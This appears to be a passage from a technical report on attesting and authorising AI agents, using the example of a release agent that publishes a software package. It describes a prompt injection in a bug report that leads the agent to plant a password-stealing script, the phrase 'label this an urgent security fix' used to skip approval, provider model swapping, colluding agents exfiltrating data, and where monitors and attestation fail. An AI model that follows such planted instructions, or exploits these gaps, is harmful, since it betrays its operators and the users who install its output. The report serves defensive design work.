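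3. The agent sends the evidence to the registry, which forwards it to the verifier without having to understand it.
4. The verifier checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates and checks the nonce. It compares the measurements of the firmware, kernel, agent and model with the reference values.
5. The verifier signs a result, which might amount to "approved build of the release agent, holding this public key", and returns it to the registry.
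6. The registry confirms that the holder of that key signed the publishing request. It then applies its own rules about who may publish the library.

Birkholz and colleagues call this the background-check model, because the registry checks with the verifier much as an employer checks with a candidate's old university. In their passport model, the agent goes to the verifier first, receives the signed result and carries it to any service that accepts that verifier. A passport would suit a busy registry better, since it wouldn't have to wait for a verifier at every release, but the result may be hours old when the agent shows it.

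A fresh nonce shows that the chip signed the evidence after the challenge, but the measurements may date from a start-up weeks earlier. Timestamps are an alternative, but they need a clock the verifier can trust, and Birkholz and colleagues note that many TEEs have only an outside clock. In a third method, a distributor periodically sends a new identifier to both the attester and the verifier, and the attester includes the latest one in its evidence. With all three methods, the machine's state can change right after it signs.

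RFC 9711 defines a format for these messages, the Entity Attestation Token (EAT). An EAT is either a JWT, the kind of signed text that SPIRE can issue, or its compact binary equivalent. A simple EAT contains a nonce, a permanent serial number for the device, a code for the manufacturer, and the name and version of the software. The nonce must have at least 64 bits of unpredictability. One token can enclose another, so a machine's token could include its GPU's token.

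An EAT can carry either the attester's evidence or the verifier's result, and no claim in it is compulsory. Two valid EATs can therefore differ greatly in what they establish. A verifier may compare a measurement with reference values and report a pass, or it may copy a claim from the evidence without checking it. Lundblade and colleagues leave it to each relying party to find out which. A registry that receives a signed result containing "release-agent, version 3.1" would need to determine whether the verifier confirmed that claim or only copied it.

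### Why the key belongs in the report

Step 2 puts a hash of the agent's public key into the report. Without this hash, an attacker could run a malicious agent on a laptop and rent a cloud machine that runs the approved build. The laptop would send a request to publish, receive the nonce and forward it to the rented machine, which would return a genuine report. The laptop would then attach this report to its own request. The signature, measurements and nonce would all be correct, but the report would describe the rented machine instead of the laptop.

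If the report includes the public key, the trick fails because the laptop doesn't have the private key needed to sign the publishing request. This depends on the approved software keeping the private key inside the VM. The measurement only shows which software the VM loaded, so someone has to have read that software and confirmed that it keeps the key there.

The measurements still don't show the registry whose VM it is, because a stranger can rent a machine, run an exact copy of the approved build and get the same measurements. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to admit only the laptops it owns to its network, not every healthy laptop of the same make. So the library's company must still tie the new key to its own name, for instance by having its SPIRE server issue a certificate for the key. Otsuka and colleagues say that copies of a model can't be told apart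 without some binding to hardware. This arrangement supplies one, because each copy has a different key.

The company can also make passing the check a condition of getting a key. RFC 9334 describes a manufacturer that sells devices containing a valuable machine-learning model in encrypted form. The manufacturer's server sends the decryption key only to a device that passes attestation. The system in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* does something similar whenever a VM starts. A small program attests the machine early in the boot process, and the VM receives the key to its encrypted disk in a form that only it can decrypt. An altered VM would be unable to open the disk. After booting, the VM repeats its attestation roughly every 72 minutes.

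For the release agent, the company's identity server could withhold the `release-agent` certificate until the VM proves that it has loaded the approved build. This is much simpler for the registry, which would receive an ordinary certificate and wouldn't have to handle anything specific to the chip. It protects the company well against a tampering host but doesn't protect the registry against the company, which chooses the builds and runs the check. That may not matter if the registry only needs to confirm that the company wants a release, but it would matter if the registry required a build that had passed an outside review.

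Nobody can take a key back once the VM has it, so the company would want the certificate to expire quickly, as SPIRE's do after an hour, and would want to repeat the attestation before issuing a new one.

### Several agents in one machine

A confidential VM has one launch measurement, however many agents it contains. If the company runs its release agent and a documentation agent in the same VM, the hardware report is the same for both. Giving each agent its own VM would separate them, but AMD's technology allows only about 500 confidential VMs on one machine, and each must start its own operating system.

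Omega runs many agents in one VM and tells them apart using a method Bodea and colleagues call *differential attestation*. Its core is the Trusted Agent Platform (TAP), a name Kurtz and Krawiecka use for the whole system. Omega uses a feature of AMD's processors that divides a VM into privilege levels. The trusted monitor runs at the highest level. The TAP runs at the next level, along with the orchestrator, which starts agents and passes their messages. The agents run at the lowest level. Each agent has its own memory and no direct access to the network, so everything it sends to a tool or another agent goes through the orchestrator.

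Omega does the slow part of attestation once and a quick part for every task. At the start, the user sends a nonce and receives the processor's report, whose user data contains a public key and the hash of the GPU's report. The user checks these and sets up an encrypted connection. Omega then measures an agent's code, model and policy the first time they are needed and stores the results, because hashing a large model is slow. For each task, it measures only the input, the user's rules and the output, and combines these with the stored measurements and a new nonce in a short report.

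In the example, the release agent and the documentation agent would share the processor's report and the model's measurement, but their short reports would contain different measurements of the agent's code. Two sessions of the release agent would have the same code measurement but different inputs and outputs, so an investigator could match a report to the afternoon session. The report provides slightly less than the permanent instance names that Chan and colleagues proposed, because it identifies a piece of work rather than a continuing agent.

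The processor signs a report on the platform. Omega's own software produces the short reports, and a user trusts them because the processor's report shows that this software is genuine. A bug in the software could still attribute one agent's work to another.

Bodea and colleagues checked the protocol with Tamarin, a tool for formally verifying cryptographic protocols. They proved that when a user accepts a short report, a genuine Omega instance computed the result, even if an attacker can read and alter all the network traffic. The proof assumes that the processor's and the GPU's own attestation work, and it covers the protocol's design, not its implementation. The prototype doesn't yet have the isolation by privilege level, and the evaluation ran without that isolation or the measured start-up. Both keep a hostile agent away from the software that measures it, so there is no experimental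 evidence yet that Omega keeps agents apart as designed.

### Attaching the evidence to an action

For the registry, the action that matters most is the upload of version 4.2. Agent software can keep a signed log of what the agent did and who approved it, but a compromised agent could write a false log and sign it correctly. Sokolov's paper, first posted in June 2026, proposes combining such a log with RATS evidence so that a reviewer can also see the machine's state at the time.

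The method again relies on the data that software can add to a signed report. The agent's software hashes the recorded outcome of the action and includes the hash and a fresh nonce in the TPM's quote. One of the registers contains a measurement of the model. If anyone later changes the recorded outcome, its hash will no longer match the one in the quote.

Sokolov tried four cases:

- With the expected measurements and a fresh nonce, the check passed, which the paper labels "Attested".
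- With a different value in the model's register, the signature was still valid but the registers no longer matched the reference, and the verdict was "Contested".
- An old quote failed against a new nonce, and the verdict was "Expired".
- A forged outcome attached to a genuine quote failed the signature check, so the verifier rejected it without giving a verdict.

A separate verdict covers whether the action had proper approval, so an action can be both authorised and contested. For example, the company might have approved version 4.2, and the log might be in order, while the registers show that someone had swapped the model.

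This very small experiment used one workstation, a software imitation of a TPM, a stripped-down verifier and an invented log. The "model measurement" was a made-up value, not the hash of a real model. Sokolov acknowledges these limits and says that the technique is old and already supported by Intel SGX. The four results are predictable from how hashes and signatures work. They show that existing TPM tools can carry the binding, but the experiment didn't test whether it would work on real hardware or withstand an attack.

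Another limit is that a TPM signs whatever hash the software gives it. A valid quote therefore shows that software on a machine in this state submitted this outcome, but the reviewer has to trust that the software submitted the true one. Rerunning the model can't confirm the outcome either, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and may give a different answer the second time.

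Bicakci's design, for funding agencies that use a model to help assess grant applications, also records the input. The signed bundle contains hashes of the original application and of the cleaned-up text that the model received, along with the measurement of the model and scoring rules, the time and the output. For the release agent, the equivalent would be hashes of the source code and bug reports it worked from and of the package it produced. The registry could compare the package hash with the file it received. The malicious Nx releases would have had no such record, but npm would have blocked them only if it had required one.

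### Whom the registry trusts now

If everything works, the registry no longer has to trust the cloud host about what is running or the creator about which build it is, though it has to trust some other parties instead.

| Party | What the registry accepts from it | What could follow if it is wrong or dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | The signing key exists only inside a genuine chip, and the chip isolates and measures correctly | Someone can forge a report for any software |
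| Firmware supplier | The code that runs first measures the next component honestly | A false measurement appears under a valid signature |
| Verifier | It checked the signatures, the nonce and the measurements | Any agent can pass, or honest ones fail |
| Publisher of reference values | A given hash belongs to the build it names, and that build is acceptable | A harmful build passes every check |

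One company can fill several of these roles. NVIDIA both certifies its GPUs and publishes the reference values for them, so a registry that distrusts NVIDIA gains nothing by checking one against the other. The verifier's job is easier to move to another party or share among several. The registry can do it itself, or several verifiers can check the same machine, as in the decentralised network above, which aims to stop any one of them from manipulating the outcome. RFC 9334 also allows a relying party to require that the verifier attest its own software first.

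The publisher of reference values is the weakest point for the registry. A hash is only a number, so someone has to state that it stands for version 3.1 of the release agent and that this version is fit to publish packages. If only the creator does so, the registry still relies on the creator's opinion of its own product.

Even then, the creator has committed itself to a particular build, because any other build would produce a different measurement. If a verifier has the hash of the advertised model's weights and receives a measurement of the weights actually loaded, it can detect a creator that secretly serves a cheaper model. Kurtz and Krawiecka suggest, as a speculative extension, that an agent with a fixed set of tools could have those tools measured at start-up too, so that the registry would have a record of them.

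To learn whether the build is good, the registry needs an independent reviewer to examine it and sign the hash. Kurtz and Krawiecka observe that the assurance can only be as strong as that examination. Every update to the agent, its instructions or its model produces a new hash, and the reviewer has to decide whether to examine the new build or approve it without another examination.

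## What does a valid attestation leave unknown about an agent's behaviour?

Suppose an independent reviewer has examined version 3.1 of the release agent and signed its hash. The library company's machine sends a fresh hardware report, and every measurement matches. The registry might reason that the reviewer approved this build, that this build is running, and that its next action is therefore acceptable. The last step doesn't follow, because an action depends on more than the build:

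action = F(build, input, chance)

The build includes the model's weights, the agent's program and its standing instructions, all of which attestation can identify. The input is everything the agent reads while it works. Chance is the randomness in the model's choice of words.

A reviewer can often work out from a simple program's code what the program will do with any input. But a coding agent may treat any text it reads as an instruction, so one sentence in a bug report can change its behaviour as much as rewriting its program would.

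Testing gives only limited assurance. If the reviewer runs 1,000 trial tasks and sees no unacceptable action, a standard rule of thumb puts the true failure rate below 0.3% (3/1,000) with 95% confidence. But that bound only applies to tasks like those in the trial, and an attacker can choose a different kind of input and needs only one that works.

The problem is older than language models. Haldar, Chandra and Franz pointed out in *Semantic Remote Attestation* (2004) that people want assurance about a program's behaviour, while attestation identifies which executable file is running. Anyone who believes the file behaves well is trusting its vendor.

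### A hijacked agent passes every check

The coding agent's morning and afternoon sessions run the same build in the same confidential VM. In the afternoon, the agent reads a bug report in which an attacker has planted instructions to add a password-stealing script to version 4.2, and it follows them. The VM has loaded no new software, so its measurements are unchanged. The private key never left the VM, so the signature on the publishing request is valid. The verifier returns "approved build", and the registry accepts the malicious release.

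Otsuka and colleagues say that current methods authenticate the container of an identity but not its content. They note that a TEE will run a hijacked agent just as it would run an uncompromised one. The memory encryption that prevents the cloud host from reading the agent's memory also makes it harder for the host to notice that something is wrong.

The attack can arrive before the day of the release. Kurtz and Krawiecka list documents, emails, databases and web pages as routes for prompt injection, along with any memory the agent keeps between sessions. An instruction that the agent saved to its notes in March could take effect in June, after several clean restarts. Logging a hash of each input, as some of the designs above do, would let an investigator confirm which bug report the agent read, but the hash wouldn't show that the report contained an attack.

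An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. Kurtz and Krawiecka warn that a series of individually authorised steps can produce a result nobody approved. The release agent might have permission to read the company's private settings, copy files into the package folder and publish the package. If it copies the wrong file, it publishes the company's passwords, even though it had permission for each step.

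### What a full measurement would have to cover

A hash of the agent's program isn't enough to describe the agent, even at a single moment. The table assumes that the company's software measures everything it can.

| Item | Model in the company's attested machine | Model behind its creator's interface |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A hash, taken at loading | A model name, on the creator's word |
| Runtime (the software that runs the agent and the model) | Hashes of both parts | A hash of the agent's part only |
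| System prompt | A hash | A hash of what the company sends, but not of any text the creator adds |
| Tools | Hashes of local tools and the addresses of remote ones | The same |
| Memory | A hash, which is out of date after the next write | The same for local memory, and nothing for memory the creator keeps |
| Policy (the rules that limit the agent) | A hash | A hash of the company's rules, but not of the creator's filters |

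Many leading models are available only through their creators' interfaces, so the right-hand column applies to any company that uses one of them. The creator could fill in some of the gaps by attesting its own servers.

Reading the model's replies is a poor way to identify it. In *SVIP*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a small classifier to distinguish text by Llama-2-13B from text by six smaller models. It rejected 36.1% of the Llama-2-13B text and accepted 58.9% of the smaller models' text. A better classifier might make fewer errors, but these error rates are far too high for a registry to rely on.

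### Testing which model processed a prompt

Some customers rent computing power from small providers to run open-weight models. A provider can save money by secretly running a smaller model than the customer paid for. Sun and colleagues designed a protocol for these customers, called SVIP, which requires the provider to return more than text.

The test uses *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. A platform that connects customers with providers trains some small neural networks on the hidden states of the correct model. It gives each customer a secret *s* and gives the provider only an encoded version. For each prompt *x*:

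1. The provider runs the model, feeds its hidden states and the encoded secret through one of the small networks, and returns a vector *z* of about 4 KB along with the reply.
2. The customer computes a label *y*(*x*, *s*) from the prompt and the secret, and a prediction *f*(*z*) from the vector.
3. The customer accepts the model as genuine if the distance between *f*(*z*) and *y*(*x*, *s*) is below a threshold.

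Hidden states from a different model should produce a prediction far from the label. Across five models with 13 to 70 billion parameters, the test wrongly rejected the genuine model on 3.0% to 4.4% of prompts and wrongly accepted a smaller substitute on at most 2.4%. Each side needs less than a hundredth of a second per prompt. By contrast, Sun and colleagues cite an earlier system, zkLLM, that takes 803 seconds to produce a full cryptographic proof for Llama-2-13B.

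Sun and colleagues calculate that, with both error rates below 5%, testing 30 independent prompts reduces the chance of a wrong verdict to less than 1 in 100,000. Testing many prompts suits a customer who wants to know whether a provider habitually cheats. It is less useful to a registry checking a single session, because the genuine model fails about one prompt in 30, so one failure is only weak evidence of cheating.

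Without the secret, a provider could compute a fake vector that passed 99.9% of the time without running any model. Even when the protocol uses a secret, a provider that sees enough prompts can train a smaller model to imitate the right answers, so the protocol replaces the secret every 400 to 600 prompts. It also retrains the networks after 200,000 secrets, which allows 80 to 120 million prompts between retrainings. That limit is fairly loose, because someone who had collected 200,000 secrets with their encoded versions could recover up to 40% of new secrets, depending on the model.

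SVIP needs public weights and a cooperative provider, so it can't check a closed model served through its creator's interface. The main tests used substitutes much smaller than the real model. A maliciously fine-tuned copy of the real model would probably be harder to detect because it is more similar. Because the vector comes from the prompt, a provider could in principle run the right model on the prompt and generate the reply with a cheaper one, unless a further check covers the reply.

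None of this detects prompt injection. The correct model produces the correct hidden states when it reads a poisoned bug report.

### Proving that the program ran

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, look for evidence about the agent's program that doesn't depend on a chip. Their system runs the program inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which produces a mathematical proof of what the program computed. If *C* is the registered hash of program *P*, the proof establishes that

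*P*(public input, private input) = output, and hash(*P*) = *C*

Anyone can check the proof without seeing the private input. The agent first proves that a camera image of its operator's face matches a stored template, and then that its configuration matches a hash recorded on a blockchain. It then proves each turn of the session, and each proof includes a check of the previous one, so nobody can drop or reorder a step.

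The proof doesn't cover the language model, which runs on its creator's servers. The agent proves only that the model's reply came over a genuine encrypted connection from, say, OpenAI's server. An attacker therefore can't forge a reply, but the proof doesn't show which model OpenAI used to write it.

Lin and colleagues tested the system on an ordinary computer with an Apple M1 chip. The face check, the configuration check and three turns took 73 milliseconds to run and about 162 seconds to prove, roughly 2,200 times as long. Checking a proof took between 14 and 93 milliseconds. The paper's appendix describes the proof size as constant, but in the test it grew by about 250 KB per turn and reached 1.2 MB. At these rates, a 100-turn session would take more than an hour to prove and end with a 25 MB proof.

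The paper's security analysis covers substituted code, replayed or reordered steps, fabricated data and fake identities, but not prompt injection. The paper claims that the face check prevents "command injection", but a face check only shows who is operating the agent. The poisoned bug report is genuine data, and the registered program processes it exactly as written, so the afternoon session would get a valid proof.

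### The time between the check and the action

Even a freshly signed report with a complete list of measurements would describe the past. Credentials can leave services relying on still older information. Otsuka and colleagues observe that a token may stay valid long after the conditions that justified it have changed, and that the services accepting it usually have no direct channel to its issuer.

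One response is to attest repeatedly. If the checks are *T* minutes apart and something changes at a random moment, the next check comes *T*/2 minutes later on average and *T* minutes later at most. For the TDX system with the 72-minute cycle, the average wait is 36 minutes, which is long enough to publish a package because publishing takes seconds. The registry could instead require a new report for every release, which would remove most of this delay.

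Repeating the attestation catches an operator who restarts the machine with different software. It also lets a verifier withdraw approval from a build found to have a flaw, since the next check will then fail. But it can't detect the poisoned bug report. In the toy example, the register holds 410 at start-up and will still hold 410 at every check after the agent reads the report. Restarting the agent for each release would help more, because it would clear the poisoned text from the session, provided the agent hadn't saved it to memory.

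### Attesting what a program can do

A registry that cares about behaviour could ask for evidence of it. Haldar and colleagues proposed a way to do this called *semantic remote attestation*. It applies to programs running on a language virtual machine, such as Java's, which controls every step of a program and can read its structure. A remote party first verifies the virtual machine by its hash, as in ordinary attestation. It then asks the virtual machine to check or enforce particular properties of the program, and can send its own code to do the analysis.

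For example, the remote party might require all input and output to go through a restricted interface that blocks arbitrary network connections. The virtual machine can also report on a program's inputs and state while it runs, not just at start-up.

This also makes software updates easier to handle. If a program has 10 optional patches, users may be running any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, each with a different hash. A registry that checks a property instead of a hash doesn't need a list of all the acceptable hashes. Haldar and colleagues built a prototype with two small applications, one for peer-to-peer networking and one for distributed computing.

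The virtual machine's statement can be trusted only if the virtual machine can, and everything beneath it still needs ordinary attestation. The method also excludes programs compiled directly for a particular processor. A larger difficulty for AI agents is that someone has to express the desired behaviour as a property that software can check. Software can check that an agent connects only to the registry and the code host, but it can't check that the agent adds nothing harmful to version 4.2, and a model's weights have no readable structure from which to derive that property.

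### Watching what the agent does

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, apply a similar idea to AI agents on scientific computing clusters, where many users share machines and storage. They are concerned that a hijacked agent with valid credentials could send data out through its normal encrypted connection to a language model. Their system, AEGIS, compares the agent's actions with its assigned job.

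AEGIS gives each job a signed profile that sets which files the agent may read, which addresses it may contact, which tools it may run and how much data it may send. A person can write the profile or start from a template, or a language model can draft it from the task description. A monitor in the operating system records the agent's file, network and program activity, and sends a signed summary to a verifier every second. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the job, cut off its access to files, suspend it, or end it and revoke its credentials. The verifier also checks for agents that pass data to each other through shared files.

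Li and colleagues ran four attacks on one 256-core machine, three times each, and AEGIS detected all 12.

| Attack | Median data sent out before detection |
|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in shared data files | 68 bytes |
| Instructions left in a shared temporary folder by another user's job | 50 bytes |
| Instructions returned by a compromised tool | 519 bytes |
| Two agents working together to move data out | 503 bytes |

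The median delay was about half a second, mostly because the researchers launched each attack midway through a one-second reporting interval. With a ten-second interval, the delay was five seconds. Even the smallest leak could have contained a private key, since some common types are only 32 bytes long.

The runtime overhead is low. The verifier used about 0.04% of the processor's time at the one-second setting. Opening files took 24% longer in a worst-case test that only opened files, but the estimated slowdown for ten agents doing mixed work was 1.1%.

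The evidence on accuracy is thinner. In separate controlled runs, AEGIS again caught all four attacks, while three conventional tools caught two each and a fourth caught none. But the same team wrote the attacks and the detector. Removing any one of four specialised checks let exactly one attack through, and a policy based only on file paths caught nothing. AEGIS might therefore well miss a fifth attack that none of its checks anticipates. One of the four checks matches known injection phrases and is off by default. AEGIS also raised no false alarms over 42 harmless actions, but by the rule of thumb above, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 7%.

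AEGIS shows that the recorded actions stayed within the profile, as long as the operating system and the monitor have not been compromised. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only as strong as the profile, and that the system contains a violation after it has begun instead of preventing it.

If the release agent's session were hijacked, AEGIS would probably catch it reading password files or contacting an unknown server. But the agent's job requires it to edit source code and upload a package. An agent that hides a password-stealing script in version 4.2 uses the same files, tools and addresses as one that fixes a bug, so the profile would allow it, and catching the attack would require examining the package.

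### What attestation still rules out

Boing Boing's *EFF's Trusted Computing white-paper* (2003), a post about an Electronic Frontier Foundation analysis, describes the aim of attestation as detecting "unauthorized" changes to software. A defender could therefore argue that attestation was never meant to prove good behaviour. But Bechtold (2005), in *Semantic Remote Attestation*, a commentary on work by Haldar and colleagues, held that the goal is, or should be, to learn whether a program behaves maliciously.

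The defender is right about what the mechanism does. A hijacked agent with a valid report isn't a failure of attestation, since the report truthfully describes the software that the machine loaded. The mistake is to treat the report as approval of the release. If the hardware and the verifier are sound, and the approved software keeps its key inside the VM, a valid report still rules out several other attacks:

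- Someone replaced the agent's program, or edited its instructions or model, before the machine measured them.
- The cloud host copied the agent's private key out of memory.
- Someone sent the publishing request from a different machine, as the Nx attackers were able to do.

An attacker who wants to publish under the release agent's name then has to work through the approved agent, by exploiting a flaw in it or controlling what it reads. The bug report shows that this is still possible, but the attacker can do only what that agent has permission to do. If version 4.2 turns out to be malicious, the attestation also lets investigators largely set aside the possibility of a swapped program and start with what the agent read that afternoon.

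## How does a verified identity make access control finer?

A hijacked agent can do whatever its credentials permit, so the damage depends on how narrowly the registry can write those permissions. A shared key forces it to write them broadly. Suppose the release agent, a documentation agent and three engineers at the library's company all use one key. The release agent has to publish the library, the documentation agent has to edit its description page, and an engineer occasionally has to delete a broken release. The registry sees only the key, so the key must permit all of it:

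permissions of the shared key = {publish} ∪ {edit page} ∪ {delete}

The documentation agent can now delete releases, although nobody intended it to. If the registry bans the key from publishing at night, the engineers can't publish at night either. If an attacker hijacks the documentation agent, the company can't revoke its access without also revoking access for everyone else who uses the key.

Separate, verified identities would solve these problems, but a hijacked agent can still send requests under its own identity. To guard against that, the registry has to limit what each agent is allowed to do.

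### Roles and attributes

The traditional way to set limits is *role-based access control*. An administrator attaches permissions to a role, such as "publisher", and assigns people or programs to it. This is easy to manage but coarse. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, gives the example of a "support assistant" role, whose permissions ought to vary with the customer, the state of the ticket and the sensitivity of the data. A "publisher" role has the same problem, since it lets the release agent publish from any build, to any audience, at any hour.

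*Attribute-based access control* looks at the particular request. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), who defined it for US federal agencies, describe a check of attributes of the subject, the object, the operation and sometimes the environment against a policy. In the terms used here:

decision = P(subject, action, resource, context)

P is the policy, and the decision can be to allow the request, refuse it or ask a person. The subject might be "release agent, version 3.1, for the library's company", the action "publish" and the resource "the library". The context includes circumstances such as the time and the intended audience. Access control that uses these is called *context-aware*. A role can be one of the subject's attributes, so the two methods combine easily.

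Suppose the registry offers a test area that only the company's own developers can see. A policy for the release agent could treat four requests like this:

| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The approved build publishes version 4.2 to the test area | Allow | Few people can download a mistake |
| The same build publishes version 4.2 publicly | Allow once a named person approves this release | Strangers' machines will install it automatically |
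| An unknown build tries to publish | Refuse, and notify the company | Nobody has reviewed this software |
| The approved build publishes publicly at 3 a.m. on a Sunday | Hold until a second person approves | This is suspicious, but urgent fixes do happen at night |

With the shared key, the registry could still check the time and the area requested. But it couldn't detect that the build was unknown, or apply the night rule to the agent without also applying it to the engineers.

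The registry treats the unknown build and the odd hour differently because they are different kinds of evidence. Surapani and colleagues recommend fixed rules for non-negotiable requirements, and risk estimates only for deciding whether an otherwise permitted action needs extra approval or logging. An odd hour is suited to a risk estimate. If the registry combined everything into one risk score, a familiar name and a normal hour might outweigh an unreviewed build.

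More than one party may want to set limits. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, a design for an operating system for agents, allow only what every party permits:

effective permissions = developer's set ∩ operator's set ∩ set allowed in this context

If the agent's developer and the library's company both allow test and public releases, but the night rule allows only test releases, the agent can publish only to the test area. Taking the union of these permissions instead would let the most permissive policy override the others.

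### Who supplies the facts

A detailed policy is only useful if the registry can trust the facts the policy depends on. Some of these facts come from sources that a hijacked agent can't tamper with, but others come from the agent itself.

| Attribute | Supplied by | What a hijacked agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's name | The identity provider | Nothing, but it has the right name already |
| Build | The verifier of the hardware report | Nothing, but its build is still the approved one |
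| Package and audience | The request | Choose any value, though the registry then applies the rule for that value |
| Time | The registry's clock | Wait until Monday morning |
| Approval | A person, using their own device | Make the release look routine |
| Purpose, such as "urgent security fix" | The agent | Write whatever the attacker wants |

The last row is the dangerous one. A company might sensibly want urgent security fixes to go out without approval, but if the agent decides what counts as urgent, an attacker only has to plant the words "label this an urgent security fix" in a bug report. The name, build and time would all be correct, and the registry would publish the malicious release without approval.

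An access decision is therefore no more reliable than its least reliable necessary input. Suppose the verifier wrongly passes an unknown build only once in 10,000 attempts. That protects well against someone running an unknown build, but it doesn't stop an attacker who has hijacked the approved build, because that build passes verification. If the agent's stated purpose is the only remaining condition, the attack succeeds as often as the attacker can get the agent to state a false one.

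Adding conditions also increases the number of honest releases wrongly refused. If a release must pass four independent checks and each wrongly fails an honest release 1% of the time, the registry will reject 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%, of honest releases. Surapani and colleagues see the same problem when a system has no trustworthy source for an attribute, because it must then either refuse too much or rely on information from the model it is meant to control.

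Someone also has to create the labels that policies use. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) presents SEAgent, which labels each tool by the object it handles, whether it reads, writes or executes, and its sensitivity, privacy and integrity. A language model drafts these labels and people check them, though ideally the developers or service providers would write them, since they know how the tools work. A wrong label that the checkers miss would distort every later decision about that tool.

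An agent can use untrusted text in a decision, as long as the text can't change the agent's permissions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send a document to a partner's contact. The agent can use a trusted directory to identify the contact as Alice, but a retrieved document containing a request to copy in Bob as well has no authority to add him as a recipient. Similarly, the release agent can use a bug report to find out which function is broken, but the report shouldn't be able to add a second package to the agent's permissions.

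The registry cannot easily enforce that rule because it never receives the bug report. Surapani and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off. A check close to the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass, while a check at the service is harder to bypass but may have little information beyond the credential. They recommend layers of checks. The company's software could look for suspicious instructions, and the registry would make the final decision about the package.

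### The Agent Authenticator

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, published in November 2026, is meant to give the service trustworthy facts without relying on the model. It borrows from passkeys, which replace website passwords with a private key held on the user's phone or computer.

The design divides the agent's side into three parts. The *agent* is the model-driven program and everything it starts, all of which the design treats as untrusted. The *runtime* launches the agent and controls its network connections. The *authenticator* is a separate background program that holds the keys and signs requests. The model never receives a private key, so an attacker who hijacks it can request signatures but can't steal the key.

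Each key works at only one service, so the release agent would have one key for the registry and another for the code host.

The runtime also supplies the address of the service, which it takes from the live encrypted connection. If a poisoned bug report sends the agent to a fake copy of the registry's login page, the model might be fooled, but the authenticator would have no key for that address, so it couldn't sign. Browsers protect passkeys from fake websites in the same way. This protection doesn't help if the attacker sends the agent to a service it is supposed to use.

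#### Assurance levels

Hardware makers all have their own attestation formats, and a registry would have trouble supporting every one. Ganesan reduces them to four assurance levels:

| Level | Where the key is | What malware on the machine might do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | In ordinary software | Copy the key |
| AL1 | In the system's key store without hardware isolation, or there is only a cloud workload identity | Extract the key or borrow the identity after taking over the system |
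| AL2 | In dedicated secure hardware, such as a TPM | Ask the hardware to sign, but not copy the key |
| AL3 | In a TEE that also isolates the agent's code, with the runtime measured | Little, unless it gets inside the TEE |

The registry can then apply a simple rule, such as "publishing requires AL2 and human approval", to machines with any brand of chip. A developer's laptop would typically reach AL2, and a confidential cloud machine could reach AL3.

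But the levels don't give the registry all the information it might need. AL2 protects the key but doesn't show which program is using it. Even at AL3, the level number alone doesn't identify the build, because two quite different agents could both run in a TEE. To tell the approved build from the unknown one in the earlier table, the registry would still need the measurement, or a verifier's statement that the measurement matched.

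#### Mandates and approval

A *mandate* is a statement signed by a person that sets out what an agent may do. One for the release agent might contain:

- *Agent:* the hash of the release agent's public key for the registry
- *Protection:* AL2 or higher, with the authenticator named
- *Service:* the package registry
- *Actions:* publish this library to the test area, or publish it publicly
- *Fresh approval:* required for every public release
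- *Delegation:* not allowed
- *Expiry:* Friday at 18:00

To set this up, the registry sends a nonce, and the authenticator creates a key in secure hardware and attests it. The authenticator shows the company's release manager a plain-language version of the mandate, which she signs with her ordinary passkey. The registry checks everything and links the agent's key to her account. It can later revoke that key without affecting her login.

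Publishing version 4.2 would then go as follows:

1. The agent asks to publish. The registry sends a fresh challenge, and the runtime supplies the registry's address.
2. The authenticator checks that the mandate permits the action and hasn't expired.
3. Because the release is public, the authenticator sends a summary to the release manager's phone. Her approval signs a hash that covers this action and this challenge, so nobody can reuse it for version 4.3.
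4. The authenticator signs the request, including a hash of the mandate, the assurance level and a counter that rises with every signature.
5. The registry checks the key, address, challenge, signature, counter, mandate, assurance level and approval. If all are in order, it issues a short-lived access token that works only with the agent's key.

The counter helps detect copied keys. If the registry receives number 58 twice, two copies of the key may be in use, so the registry revokes it.

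The approval in step 3 is the strongest part of this for the registry, since a hijacked agent can't forge the release manager's signature. But she can judge only what the request shows her. A summary such as "publish version 4.2 publicly" would let her stop a release she never wanted, but it wouldn't reveal a password-stealing script inside one she was expecting. Surapani and colleagues suggest that approval requests also show the data involved and the sources that influenced the action. A note that the session had read bug reports from strangers might prompt her to inspect the package, unless she approves so many releases that she has stopped reading the requests.

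Because Ganesan has not built the full system, he reports no measurements of its speed, usability or security. His security analysis is informal, and he leaves formal verification for later. He estimates that the design would have blocked three of five real or demonstrated attacks and contained the other two.

The verdict on the Nx theft is "blocked", on the grounds that no credentials would have been on disk to steal. That would be true only if the developers had also moved their own passwords, keys and tokens off the disk. Even if the agent was well protected, an attacker could still have stolen an engineer's old npm token from a text file.

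### Linking an agent to a person

A mandate needs a reliable connection to the person behind it. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, proposed one based on OpenID Connect, the system behind many "log in with" buttons. It uses three tokens:

- The *user's ID token*, issued by the login provider, identifies the release manager.
- The *agent-ID token* identifies the release agent and can include its capabilities and known limitations.
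- The *delegation token*, signed by the release manager, refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and until when.

A service that receives all three can check who delegated the task, to which agent, and with what limits. Without the delegation token, the registry could verify that both the manager and the agent existed, but not that she had asked it to do anything.

South and colleagues distinguish between limiting resources, such as particular files or packages, and limiting tasks, such as "prepare the next release". People naturally describe tasks, but ordinary software enforces resource limits much more reliably. South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate the person's instructions into formal rules, which the person then checks. "Work on projectAlpha but stay out of the financial folders" would become a list of folders the agent may and may not open. They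 leave open how accurate the translation would be. If it is wrong, a careless reviewer could sign a rule that grants more access than they intended.

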